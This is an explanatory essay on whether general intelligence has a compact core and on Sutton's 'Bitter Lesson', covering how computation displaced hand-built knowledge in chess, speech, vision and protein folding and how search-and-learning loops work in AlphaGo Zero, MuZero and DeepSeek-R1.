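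Sceptics ask why nobody has found the core when it would be worth so much money. Supporters compare it to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof that takes generations to find may still be short. Other critics suspect that the core seems simple mainly because nobody knows what it is. The main ideas behind language models, such as the transformer's method of combining information from different words, also fit on about a page.

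Engineers may already have found much of the core. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* presents the brain as a general computer with a universal learning algorithm, a design that is simple but very powerful. It adds that some deep neural networks develop internal representations similar to those in the corresponding regions of the cortex. If that similarity is widespread, the cortex is weaker evidence for an undiscovered method, because known methods may already do much the same thing.

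### Poggio's search for principles

Tomaso Poggio, who studies both brains and machine learning at MIT, is looking for a different kind of compact account, a set of principles that explain why learning works at all. Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, compare today's AI to electricity between Volta's work in 1800 and Maxwell's in 1864, when people could build useful devices but had no theory of them. They argue that because evolution and engineering have both produced intelligence, the principles behind the two kinds of intelligence are probably shared or closely connected. They propose two such principles.

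*Sparse compositionality* means that the functions worth learning consist of many small steps, each with only a few inputs. Take a function that reads 20 bits and returns one bit. A table of its values has 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. If the function is a tree of steps that each combine two bits, it needs only 19 steps with four table entries each, or 76 entries in total. A deep network with a similar structure has far fewer numbers to learn. Poggio and Gabrieli argue that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this kind of structure.

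That structure alone does not make a function learnable. For example, whether the number of ones among the 20 bits is odd can be computed in 19 small steps, but if the bits are random, knowing any 19 of them does not help predict the answer. A training method that works by small improvements therefore has almost nothing to guide it, as in Minsky's mesa phenomenon. *Genericity* is the assumption that the functions people care about are easier to learn, because individual inputs have some direct effect on the result and small disturbances do not change it much. Training can then make progress from almost any starting point.

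The evidence for genericity is weaker. Poggio and Gabrieli call it a conjecture. Two months later, in the draft book *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, Poggio (2026) described both principles as logical inevitabilities, though the draft still has a chapter called "More on Genericity Conjecture". He derives genericity from the assumption that the choice of coordinates should not matter, so the conclusion is only as certain as that assumption. If both principles hold, they would help explain why simple training methods succeed on so many tasks, but the particular solutions that training finds could still be as complicated as Sutton expects.

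### One general method or many narrow ones?

A system with a short description may still rely on many separate methods, so *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* defines compactness by how a system works. The *compact hypothesis* is that some efficient methods work across real-world problems in general without being assembled from narrower ones. The *ensemble hypothesis* is that efficient general ability always comes from many narrow methods, plus some way to choose, combine or create them. AIXI's equation fits on one line, but AIXI is not compact in this sense because the equation draws on every possible program.

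If intelligence is compact, a better method of prediction should help in medicine, engineering and finance at once, and a single discovery could make a system much more capable very quickly. If it is an ensemble, a system has to learn each field separately. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* argues that progress would then be much slower, and that strongly superhuman intelligence might not be worth the cost. The economic part of this argument is tentative. It relies on a model in which better predictions pay off as they would for an insurer, with steeply diminishing returns, and it does not cover markets where the best predictor earns most of the profit.

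The brain provides evidence for both hypotheses. Damage to one area of the visual cortex can leave people unable to tell faces apart while they still recognise objects, and a much rarer condition has the opposite effect. This suggests separate mechanisms for faces and objects. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* treats this narrowing as strong evidence against a fully general method of perception. In people born blind, however, the visual cortex handles other tasks, such as reading braille, so at least some of its specialisation depends on the signals it receives.

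These findings are compatible if a general learning process builds specialised parts. A learner with limited capacity would get better at distinguishing the faces it sees every day and might lose the ability to distinguish others. The narrowing is therefore evidence against a general method in the finished brain, but not against a general method of learning. Artificial networks may also have a short, general training method that produces many narrow procedures in the trained network. This is close to Sutton's view.

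### What evidence would favour each view?

Transfer between unrelated tasks is the most direct test of the compact hypothesis. Researchers could train a system intensively in one field and measure how much less data it then needs in another. A large reduction across many fields would favour a compact method, and a negligible one would favour an ensemble. Training on random programs slightly improved performance on other tasks, but this supports the compact hypothesis only weakly, because those tasks were small and may have shared steps with the programs.

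An algorithm that reached broad competence without imitating human text, using little computation, would be nearly conclusive evidence for an undiscovered simple core. Supporters of this idea have predicted that no language model will ever found a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. If one did, it would be hard to maintain that language models lack the core of intelligence. Poggio's principles would gain support if researchers could use them to predict, before training, which functions a network will learn easily and how much data it will need. If networks routinely learned important functions with no simple direct effects to guide them, that would be evidence against genericity.

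Marr's Type 2 is harder to confirm. People can show that a short description exists by writing it down, but no general method can find the shortest one. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, whose proof method Legg adapted, showed that above a certain level of complexity no formal system can prove that an object has no shorter description. So the claim that a trained network is its own simplest description can only become more plausible as attempts to simplify the network fail.

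## Where has computation beaten built-in human knowledge?

Engineers can compare two programs without knowing whether either has a short description. In chess, speech recognition and several other fields, researchers built programs for the same tasks, some relying mainly on built-in knowledge and others mainly on computation. Sutton bases "The Bitter Lesson" on the results, so his argument depends on how accurately he describes them.

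### What Sutton claims

Sutton sums up the history of AI in four observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses search and learning to exploit more computation.

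He singles out search and learning because both seem to keep improving however much computation becomes available. A faster computer lets a search look further ahead and a learning program go through more examples, but it doesn't improve a fixed rule, such as the rule that a queen is worth nine pawns.

Sutton's claim applies only to the long run, because it depends on computation getting cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. Sutton concludes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation." Researchers could in principle combine computation with built-in knowledge, but he thinks that in practice the two compete for researchers' time, and that built-in knowledge makes methods more complicated and harder to scale up.

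He is vague about how long the long run is. He expects far more computation to become available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. But his own examples took decades, and Go programs needed about 20 years longer than chess programs to beat the best players.

### Chess

Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory in 1997 to massive, deep search. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, put Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions per second, 200 times the rate in Shannon's example.

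But Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Its evaluation function, a much longer version of Shannon's scoring formula, had about 8,000 features, and its designers set many of the weights by hand. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

Speed alone would not have been enough either. Deep Blue typically looked about six moves ahead for each side. By Shannon's estimate, that involves 10¹⁸ lines of play:

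10¹⁸ lines ÷ (2 × 10⁸ lines per second) = 5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 160 years

Deep Blue took about three minutes to choose a move because it skipped lines of play that could not affect the choice. This shortcut works in many two-player games, so it is a general search method rather than built-in knowledge of chess.

Deep Blue therefore supports Sutton's claim about search, but it does not show that chess knowledge had become useless. Later programs come closer to showing that. In 2017, AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. In 2023, the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, removed its handwritten evaluation and relied entirely on a neural network. Handwritten chess knowledge had remained useful in top programs for more than 20 years after Kasparov's defeat.

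### Speech recognition

In the 1970s DARPA, a research agency of the US military, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Sutton reports that newer, statistical programs based on *hidden Markov models* beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, such as parts of sounds, each of which produces acoustic signals with certain probabilities. The program estimates these probabilities from recordings, then searches for the words most likely to have produced the signal.

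The best program when the competition ended in 1976 was Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, which had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and understood about 95% of the test sentences. Harpy searched a huge network of possible sentences, as Sutton would recommend, but people had written the network's grammar and pronunciations, so the competition is a less clear-cut example of computation beating human knowledge. Statistical models became the dominant approach in the field during the following decade.

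Deep learning later made speech recognition much more accurate. Researchers measure accuracy by the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. In 2011 a team at Microsoft used a deep neural network to reduce this rate from 27.4% to 18.5% on a standard set of telephone conversations. By 2017 Microsoft had reached 5.1%. The 2011 system still contained a hidden Markov model and a dictionary of pronunciations. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, has neither, and learned from 680,000 hours of recordings. Researchers removed built-in knowledge from speech recognition step by step over more than 40 years.

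### Image recognition

Early programs for recognising objects relied on features that people had designed. SIFT, for example, finds distinctive points in a picture and describes the pattern of light and dark around each.

*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) identifies the 2012 ImageNet competition as the turning point. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. AlexNet, a neural network, missed the right category 15.3% of the time, an error rate more than 10 percentage points below those of earlier programs. By 2015 the winning network's error rate had fallen to 3.6%.

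KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) points out that AlexNet's design differed little from that of LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, compared with three in LeNet-5. The main changes were that it ran on graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, and learned from ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs. It also had about 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. This case fits Sutton's argument well, because an old method became far better mainly through more computation and data.

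Both networks nevertheless contain built-in knowledge. *Convolution* applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere. Suppose a layer takes in a black-and-white image of 200 by 200 pixels and produces an output of the same size. Connecting every pixel to every output requires 40,000 × 40,000 weights, or 1.6 billion, while a convolution that covers 5 by 5 pixels at a time requires 25. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks have such knowledge built in, but he stresses that it is limited to convolution and certain invariances.

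With enough data, networks can do without convolution too. Convolution works because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be related. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives the QR code as an exception, since black and white alternate so abruptly that neighbouring pixels do not help to predict each other. Transformers assume less about which pixels are related. In 2020 Google researchers found that transformers trained on 1.3 million images were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 300 million images, the transformers had enough data to make up for their weaker assumptions, and they matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

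The number of examples a network needs also depends on the kind of data. A visual computing laboratory at Brown University (2026) reports that some programs that generate three-dimensional objects learned from fewer than a million examples, and that 150,000 CT scans are enough to train a general CT model. The laboratory cautions that nobody has yet properly measured this advantage of three-dimensional data. If it is real, learning from such data might replace some built-in knowledge sooner than the history of learning from photographs suggests.

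### Protein structures

A protein of moderate length could in principle fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, so no program can try them all. In the CASP contest, programs predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 scored about 92 in 2020, where 100 is a perfect match, far ahead of its competitors.

It learned from data, but its designers also built in a lot of knowledge. Keivan (2026) lists several of their assumptions:

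- Evolution reuses structures. The program therefore compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch.
- The relative positions and rotations of the amino acids matter, and distances between them must be consistent. If A is 5 units from B and B is 6 units from C, then A cannot be more than 11 units from C. The network updates its estimates for pairs of amino acids in such triangles.
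- Physics limits the result. Training penalises atoms that overlap, and a final step adjusts the structure to lower its energy.

Keivan explains these assumptions by the shortage of data. Laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 structures, whereas language models learn from trillions of words.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped some of this knowledge. It generates the coordinates of atoms directly, with no special treatment of rotations and no training penalty for impossible chemistry. Its designers randomly rotated the training examples so that the network could learn that a protein's orientation does not matter. Dropping the built-in knowledge made it easier to cover DNA, RNA and drug molecules, where rules about amino acids don't help. But AlphaFold 3 kept the triangle updates and the comparison with related proteins, and it sometimes produces overlapping atoms or mirror images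 of the correct molecules. So far, the protein case supports a weaker version of Sutton's argument, that people can remove some built-in knowledge as methods and data improve.

### How much did computing power contribute?

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the contribution of computing power in five fields. For each, they collected records of how well programs performed and how much computing power they used, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The line for chess is:

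Elo rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80%. The formula relating search speed to rating gives about 3,090 for Deep Blue, which searched 200 million positions per second. That is rather high for a machine that beat Kasparov, rated about 2,800, by only 3½ to 2½. A typical program's rating differs from the formula's estimate by about 180 points.

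In the table, "share explained" is the proportion of the variation in performance that the fitted line accounts for. The last column gives this proportion when Thompson and colleagues compared changes in performance with changes in computing power from one data point to the next.

| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing power | Data points | Share explained | Share explained, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
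| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | Error lower by 0.33 °F | 22 | 94% | 37% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% | 18% |

Each further gain of the same size requires ten times as much computing power. The data are also limited in places. Only five of about 200 papers on protein structure reported enough information to estimate their computing power. The oil figures come only from BP, because Thompson and colleagues excluded three other companies for lack of good data. Those figures also don't account for drilling becoming harder over time.

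A larger problem is that computing power and algorithms improved over the same years, so a line fitted to computing power can also capture gains from better algorithms. The weak results for changes reflect this difficulty, though Thompson and colleagues reply that the test is very strict, since programmers may need time to make use of new hardware. They also argue that computing power causes improvement. Forecasters, for example, test whether a calculation gives better results when it runs for two hours instead of one. Such experiments show that computing power helps, but they don't show that it accounts for 88% of progress in chess. Thompson and colleagues themselves mention an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1994, which implies that better algorithms contributed much more than the remaining 12%.

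One of the paper's additional tests separates the effect of more computing power from that of better programs. The Rosetta@home project gave the same protein program more computing power and recorded the scores. The paper's text reports gains of 3% to 8% for each tenfold increase in computing power, but the fitted coefficients are 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than one point out of 100. If the coefficients are right, most of the 6.7 points in the table came from better programs.

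Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not settle Sutton's claim, because it would compare computing power with everything else, not with built-in knowledge alone. Conventional weather models solve physics equations that people wrote down. More computation makes this built-in physics more useful because it allows a finer grid, and halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions means calculating eight times as many cells. Oil companies' seismic models work similarly. In 2023 GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, beat the leading physics-based forecast on most measures, but it learned from about 40 years of weather records that a physics-based model had helped to reconstruct.

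### Did researchers change their methods?

Yousefi and Collins randomly sampled about 200 papers per year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They had three language models each read the titles and abstracts and score every paper from 0 to 10 on five scales: learning instead of engineering, search instead of handmade rules, the ability to benefit from more computation, generality, and reliance on basic principles instead of imitation of human intelligence.

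The average scores for learning and for benefiting from computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but the score for search did not. Yousefi and Collins also checked whether papers with a high total score received more citations than others from the same year. In 2015, the total score explained 17% of the variation in the logarithm of citations, and each additional point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations. The total score explained more than 10% of the variation only in 2015, 2016 and 2017, and almost none in 2021.

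This is evidence that computer-vision researchers moved towards learning, but only weak evidence that learning worked better, since researchers also cite work because it is fashionable. The error rates on ImageNet are a more direct test. Nobody compared the language models' scores with human experts' judgement, and the different models' scores for basic principles barely agreed. The models' instructions also listed gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, as an example of search. The search score should therefore have risen as neural networks spread, so the models may not have applied the definition consistently.

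### Does human ingenuity only move elsewhere?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning systems shift human ingenuity elsewhere rather than eliminate it. People design convolution, choose each network's structure and training method, and collect and label the data.

Brooks's example is a network for self-driving cars that classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The colour of a pixel depends on the lighting as well as on the object, and Brooks argued that tens of millions of training images were too few for a network to learn the relationship. Engineers could create a larger set of images, but in his view that would build in human knowledge just as much as adding a stage that corrects colours.

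Sutton's supporters can answer that labelling examples requires different knowledge from programming a solution. Someone who programs a machine to correct for changing light needs to know how people see stable colours, but someone who labels a photograph "stop sign" does not. People who use labels can therefore solve the problem without understanding the solution. People also have to design general methods less often than features for a single task. Google researchers designed the transformer for translation, and engineers now also use it for images, speech and proteins. When Econlib, a website about economics, argued in 2026 that scaling still depends on human insight, a reader replied that better general learning methods do not refute Sutton. The reader is right, because Sutton never claimed that people could stop inventing methods.

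A reader of Brooks's reply suggested a middle position, in which engineers build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. This is difficult to do in advance. Convolution does it for most photographs but not for QR codes.

Brooks also objected to the power and money that computation requires. He wrote that a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain uses 20. He also wrote that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, and that chips were no longer improving as quickly as before. Thompson and colleagues found that computing budgets in several fields had risen by orders of magnitude, so the growth in computation did not come only from cheaper chips. Sutton's argument depends on that growth. If prices stopped falling and companies could not keep spending more, built-in knowledge would again be one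 of the few ways to improve a system.

Some scientists value built-in structure because they want to understand the world as well as predict it. Keivan gives the example of astronomers, who first recorded the positions of planets in the sky and later explained them with Kepler's orbits around the sun. A structure built into a network can serve as a hypothesis of this kind. If AlphaFold's predictions get worse without the triangle updates, researchers have learned something about the problem. Sutton gives nearly the opposite advice, because he thinks building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works. The two sides want to understand different things, and neither goal shows which method will perform better.

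### Did Sutton select his cases after the fact?

Sutton discusses chess, Go, speech and vision, and wrote after computation had succeeded in all four. He might have overlooked fields in which it failed. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern but asks how far it extends beyond similar problems. In all four fields, people can tell whether an answer is right, and programs can obtain huge numbers of games, recordings or photographs. Business decisions offer much less data, and it is less reliable.

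Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that better performance always requires assumptions about the problem. They expect that, when resources are limited, a system focused on a narrow task will beat one that must also handle unrelated tasks. But a general method can produce a specialised system. AlphaZero's learning method worked for several games, while each network it trained could play only one. Sutton objects to knowledge that people put in by hand, not to specialisation that a system learns.

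Developments since March 2019 are better evidence, because Sutton could not have selected them. Vision transformers, Stockfish's new evaluation and AlphaFold 3 all moved in the direction he predicted. But nobody listed fields in 2019 and then checked every one, so these examples may be selective too. The word "eventually" also makes the prediction hard to disprove, because wherever built-in knowledge is still ahead, a supporter can say that not enough time has passed.

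A prediction about a specific piece of knowledge is easier to test. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* reports one by the computer-vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann, who expects learned representations to replace even explicit camera poses, the coordinates and angles that describe where a camera is and which way it points. This geometry is exact and has been central to the field for decades. If systems that learn from video alone overtake those that use it, the result will support Sutton's argument, because the prediction was made in advance. If they are still behind after ten years of much greater computation, that should count against the argument.

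## How do search and learning improve each other?

Search and learning, the two methods Sutton singles out, are more powerful together because each can supply what the other lacks. For example, a salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 24 cities has about 10²² routes to choose from. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* that measuring a route is easy but coming up with good ones is hard. A neural network trained on other maps can suggest promising routes, so the search has far fewer to compare. The best routes the search finds could then be used to train the network further.

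In a *search-and-learning loop*, search finds better answers than the learned system gives by itself, and training then adjusts the system to match them. The improved system guides the next search.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, after learning from games between people. DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, had learned only from games against itself, starting with completely random play.

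Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action or output, which here gives every move a probability. The other is a value between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win. The loop has five steps:

1. In each position, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that is new to the tree, and the network estimates that position's value.
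2. The program plays a move, favouring those that the simulations tried most often. It does this for both sides until the game ends.
3. The rules of Go determine the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and its values closer to the actual results.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next 25,000 games.

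At each branch of the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the simulations have tried it, and "total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves in the position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. P has the most influence at first, but the second term shrinks as N grows, so Q gradually matters more.

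Here is an invented position with three moves, c = 1 and 16 visits so far:

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 4 ÷ 12 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 × 4 ÷ 5 = 0.24 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.10 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

The next simulation tries B, although the network gave A a higher probability. If it reaches a position with an estimated value of 0.35, B's average rises to (4 × 0.25 + 0.35) ÷ 5 = 0.27. Suppose the search ends after trying A 320 times, B 1,200 times and C 80 times. The search's probabilities are then 20%, 75% and 5%, compared with the network's 60%, 30% and 10%.

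Training closes part of this gap. The network calculates its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the learning rule changes each score in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities. With a step size of 0.5, A's score falls by 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.20, B's rises by 0.225 and C's falls by 0.025. The network's new probabilities are about 51%, 39% and 10%. In practice, all positions share the same parameters, so each training step is a compromise among thousands of positions. But when a similar position comes up, the search starts from a better guess.

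Training would be circular if the network learned only from its own estimates. The search avoids this partly by looking at positions nearer the end of the game, where the winner is easier to judge. The network also learns from the final result, which the rules determine independently of its estimates. Accurate values can therefore spread backward from the end of the game over many rounds of training.

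### What search and learning each contributed

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It played on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older version used 48. Training took far more hardware. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds choosing each move in training, so if a game lasts about 200 moves, a single machine would have needed some 12 years to play the 4.9 million games, and finishing in three days would have taken about 1,500 such machines.

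A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move, and included a player that used the network without any search:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which used the same method plus human games and features | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
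| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula may not hold over such a large gap. The network alone was still almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that searched using 176 graphics processors. Training had given the network much of the benefit of that program's search without the network having to search ahead.

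*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) proves that on some tasks, no amount of training would let a network do without search entirely. The paper treats a policy as a Turing machine with a program of limited length, and shows that on certain tasks, policies with more computing steps do arbitrarily better. These tasks were constructed for the proof, so we can't conclude from it whether the same is true of Go. The paper also reports experiments on 31 tasks with a network that applies the same block of calculations repeatedly. More repetitions usually helped, often up to about five, and the network handled longer tasks better than ordinary networks with up to five times as many parameters.

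Learning from human games helped the player improve faster at first but limited how strong it became. Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves, and it was right about 60% of the time. AlphaGo Zero predicted expert moves less accurately, yet it beat the human-trained player within its first day of training. Human ingenuity still mattered in the design of the network, as Brooks would expect. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and the value in one network added about 600 more.

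### What AlphaZero and MuZero did without

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some knowledge of Go. It was given the complete rules and a network whose structure matched the board's grid. It also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its meaning, which turned every training position into eight.

AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections because they don't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. It also dropped the 400-game test and kept updating one network. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost identical settings. For each game, they used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network.

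AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute per move. DeepMind then held a 1,000-game match under normal time controls, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Its advantage therefore did not depend on the conditions of the first match, and it shows how much less search a program needs when it has a good learned policy.

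MuZero, described by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, goes further by planning without being given the rules. It learns three functions. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. The second takes a list and a possible move, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. The third produces a policy and a value from a list. Tree search then runs on these lists instead of real positions. A list only has to lead to accurate predictions of moves, values and rewards, so it need not describe the board.

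MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari video games, it beat the best previous method in 42. The table shows what each program started with:

| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No | No |
| Handmade features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Board symmetries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules for use in the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
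| The result of each game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every version needed the part of the problem specification shown in the last row. MuZero was not given the rules, but it trained in game environments that enforced them and reported who won.

Search helps a network play, and Schrittwieser and colleagues tested whether it also helps the network learn. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced MuZero's training targets with those of a standard method that does not search. The new version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Even six simulations per move during training, fewer than the number of available actions, were enough for MuZero to learn well. After training, additional search improved its Atari scores only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations, whereas in Go longer searches kept improving its play. The two may differ because MuZero's predictions are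 less accurate for Atari games.

### The loop in language models

A language model also has a policy, since it gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its builders can improve this policy by *reinforcement learning*, which means learning from rewards instead of from examples of the right answer. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a simple checker can assign the rewards by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the program on tests.

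Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe one of the clearest cases, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They started from a model that had learned to predict text and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. For each question, it wrote 16 answers, which the checker then marked. Each answer received an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the average reward of the 16) ÷ the standard deviation of the 16 rewards

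Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes every word of the correct answers more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely, but limits the size of each change so that the policy doesn't move too far at once. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

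This search is much cruder than AlphaGo Zero's. It compares complete answers and does not identify which step in a solution was wrong. It also needs some correct answers from the start, because if all 16 answers are wrong, their advantages are all zero. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would produce a correct answer in only about one of every 625 groups of 16. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random play because even a random game has a winner, but random text practically never solves a mathematical problem. This is the same difficulty as Minsky's mesa phenomenon, and DeepSeek avoided it by starting with a model that could already solve some of the problems.

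Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and about 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. It ran on 512 graphics processors for about 198 hours, at an estimated cost of $202,000. The cost was this low only because the model had already been trained on text, which DeepSeek had reported took about 2.7 million processor-hours, more than 25 times as many.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question several times and gave the most common answer, it reached 86.7%. Some of these problems might have been in the original model's training text, which extended to July 2024. DeepSeek removed matching passages but acknowledged that its filter could miss paraphrases. A better test is a Chinese competition held after that date, on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero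 scored 88.1%, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek's earlier chat model. Memorised answers therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

The answers also grew longer during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as the model began to review its work and try other approaches more often. It had learned to do some of the searching within a single answer. But it sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and its training did little for tasks such as writing. The company added example conversations and rewards based on human preferences when it trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1.

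### Does this training add new abilities?

Some researchers argue that this kind of training mainly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has. Guo and colleagues provide some support for this view. They conclude that models trained on text already have substantial potential for reasoning, and they note that the original model's training data included many worked solutions and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

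Researchers at Tsinghua University tested the idea in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. In several families of models, they found that training improved the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. For example, suppose the original model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the original model 3%. With 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves A at least once, and it solves B with a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Its average rises to 96%, while the trained model's average is only 50% because it still never solves B.

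Lucky guesses can inflate such results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. But the team checked some of the reasoning by hand, and most of it was valid. In another experiment from 2025, rewards given at random improved one model's score on a set of mathematical problems by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so that model must have had much of the ability already. The effect was much weaker or absent in other families of models.

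By contrast, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. More recent evidence comes from research mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* mentions AI runs in 2026 that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs, and a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Models could not have copied new proofs from their training text, but these results do not show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning.

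The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an ability. A model that finds a proof once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct one. Training the model to succeed on most attempts is a large practical gain, even if nothing in the proof is new to it. It also changes what the next round of training can reach, because the model may now earn rewards on problems it could almost never solve before. The Tsinghua results suggest that short training on a fixed set of problems does little to extend what a model can solve. AlphaGo Zero shows that a loop of search and learning can build nearly all of its ability from its own experience, but its checker gave useful rewards from the first game.

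### Searching for better algorithms

People wrote the learning rules in all these systems. A program can also search for learning rules, and the rules it finds affect every system that uses them.

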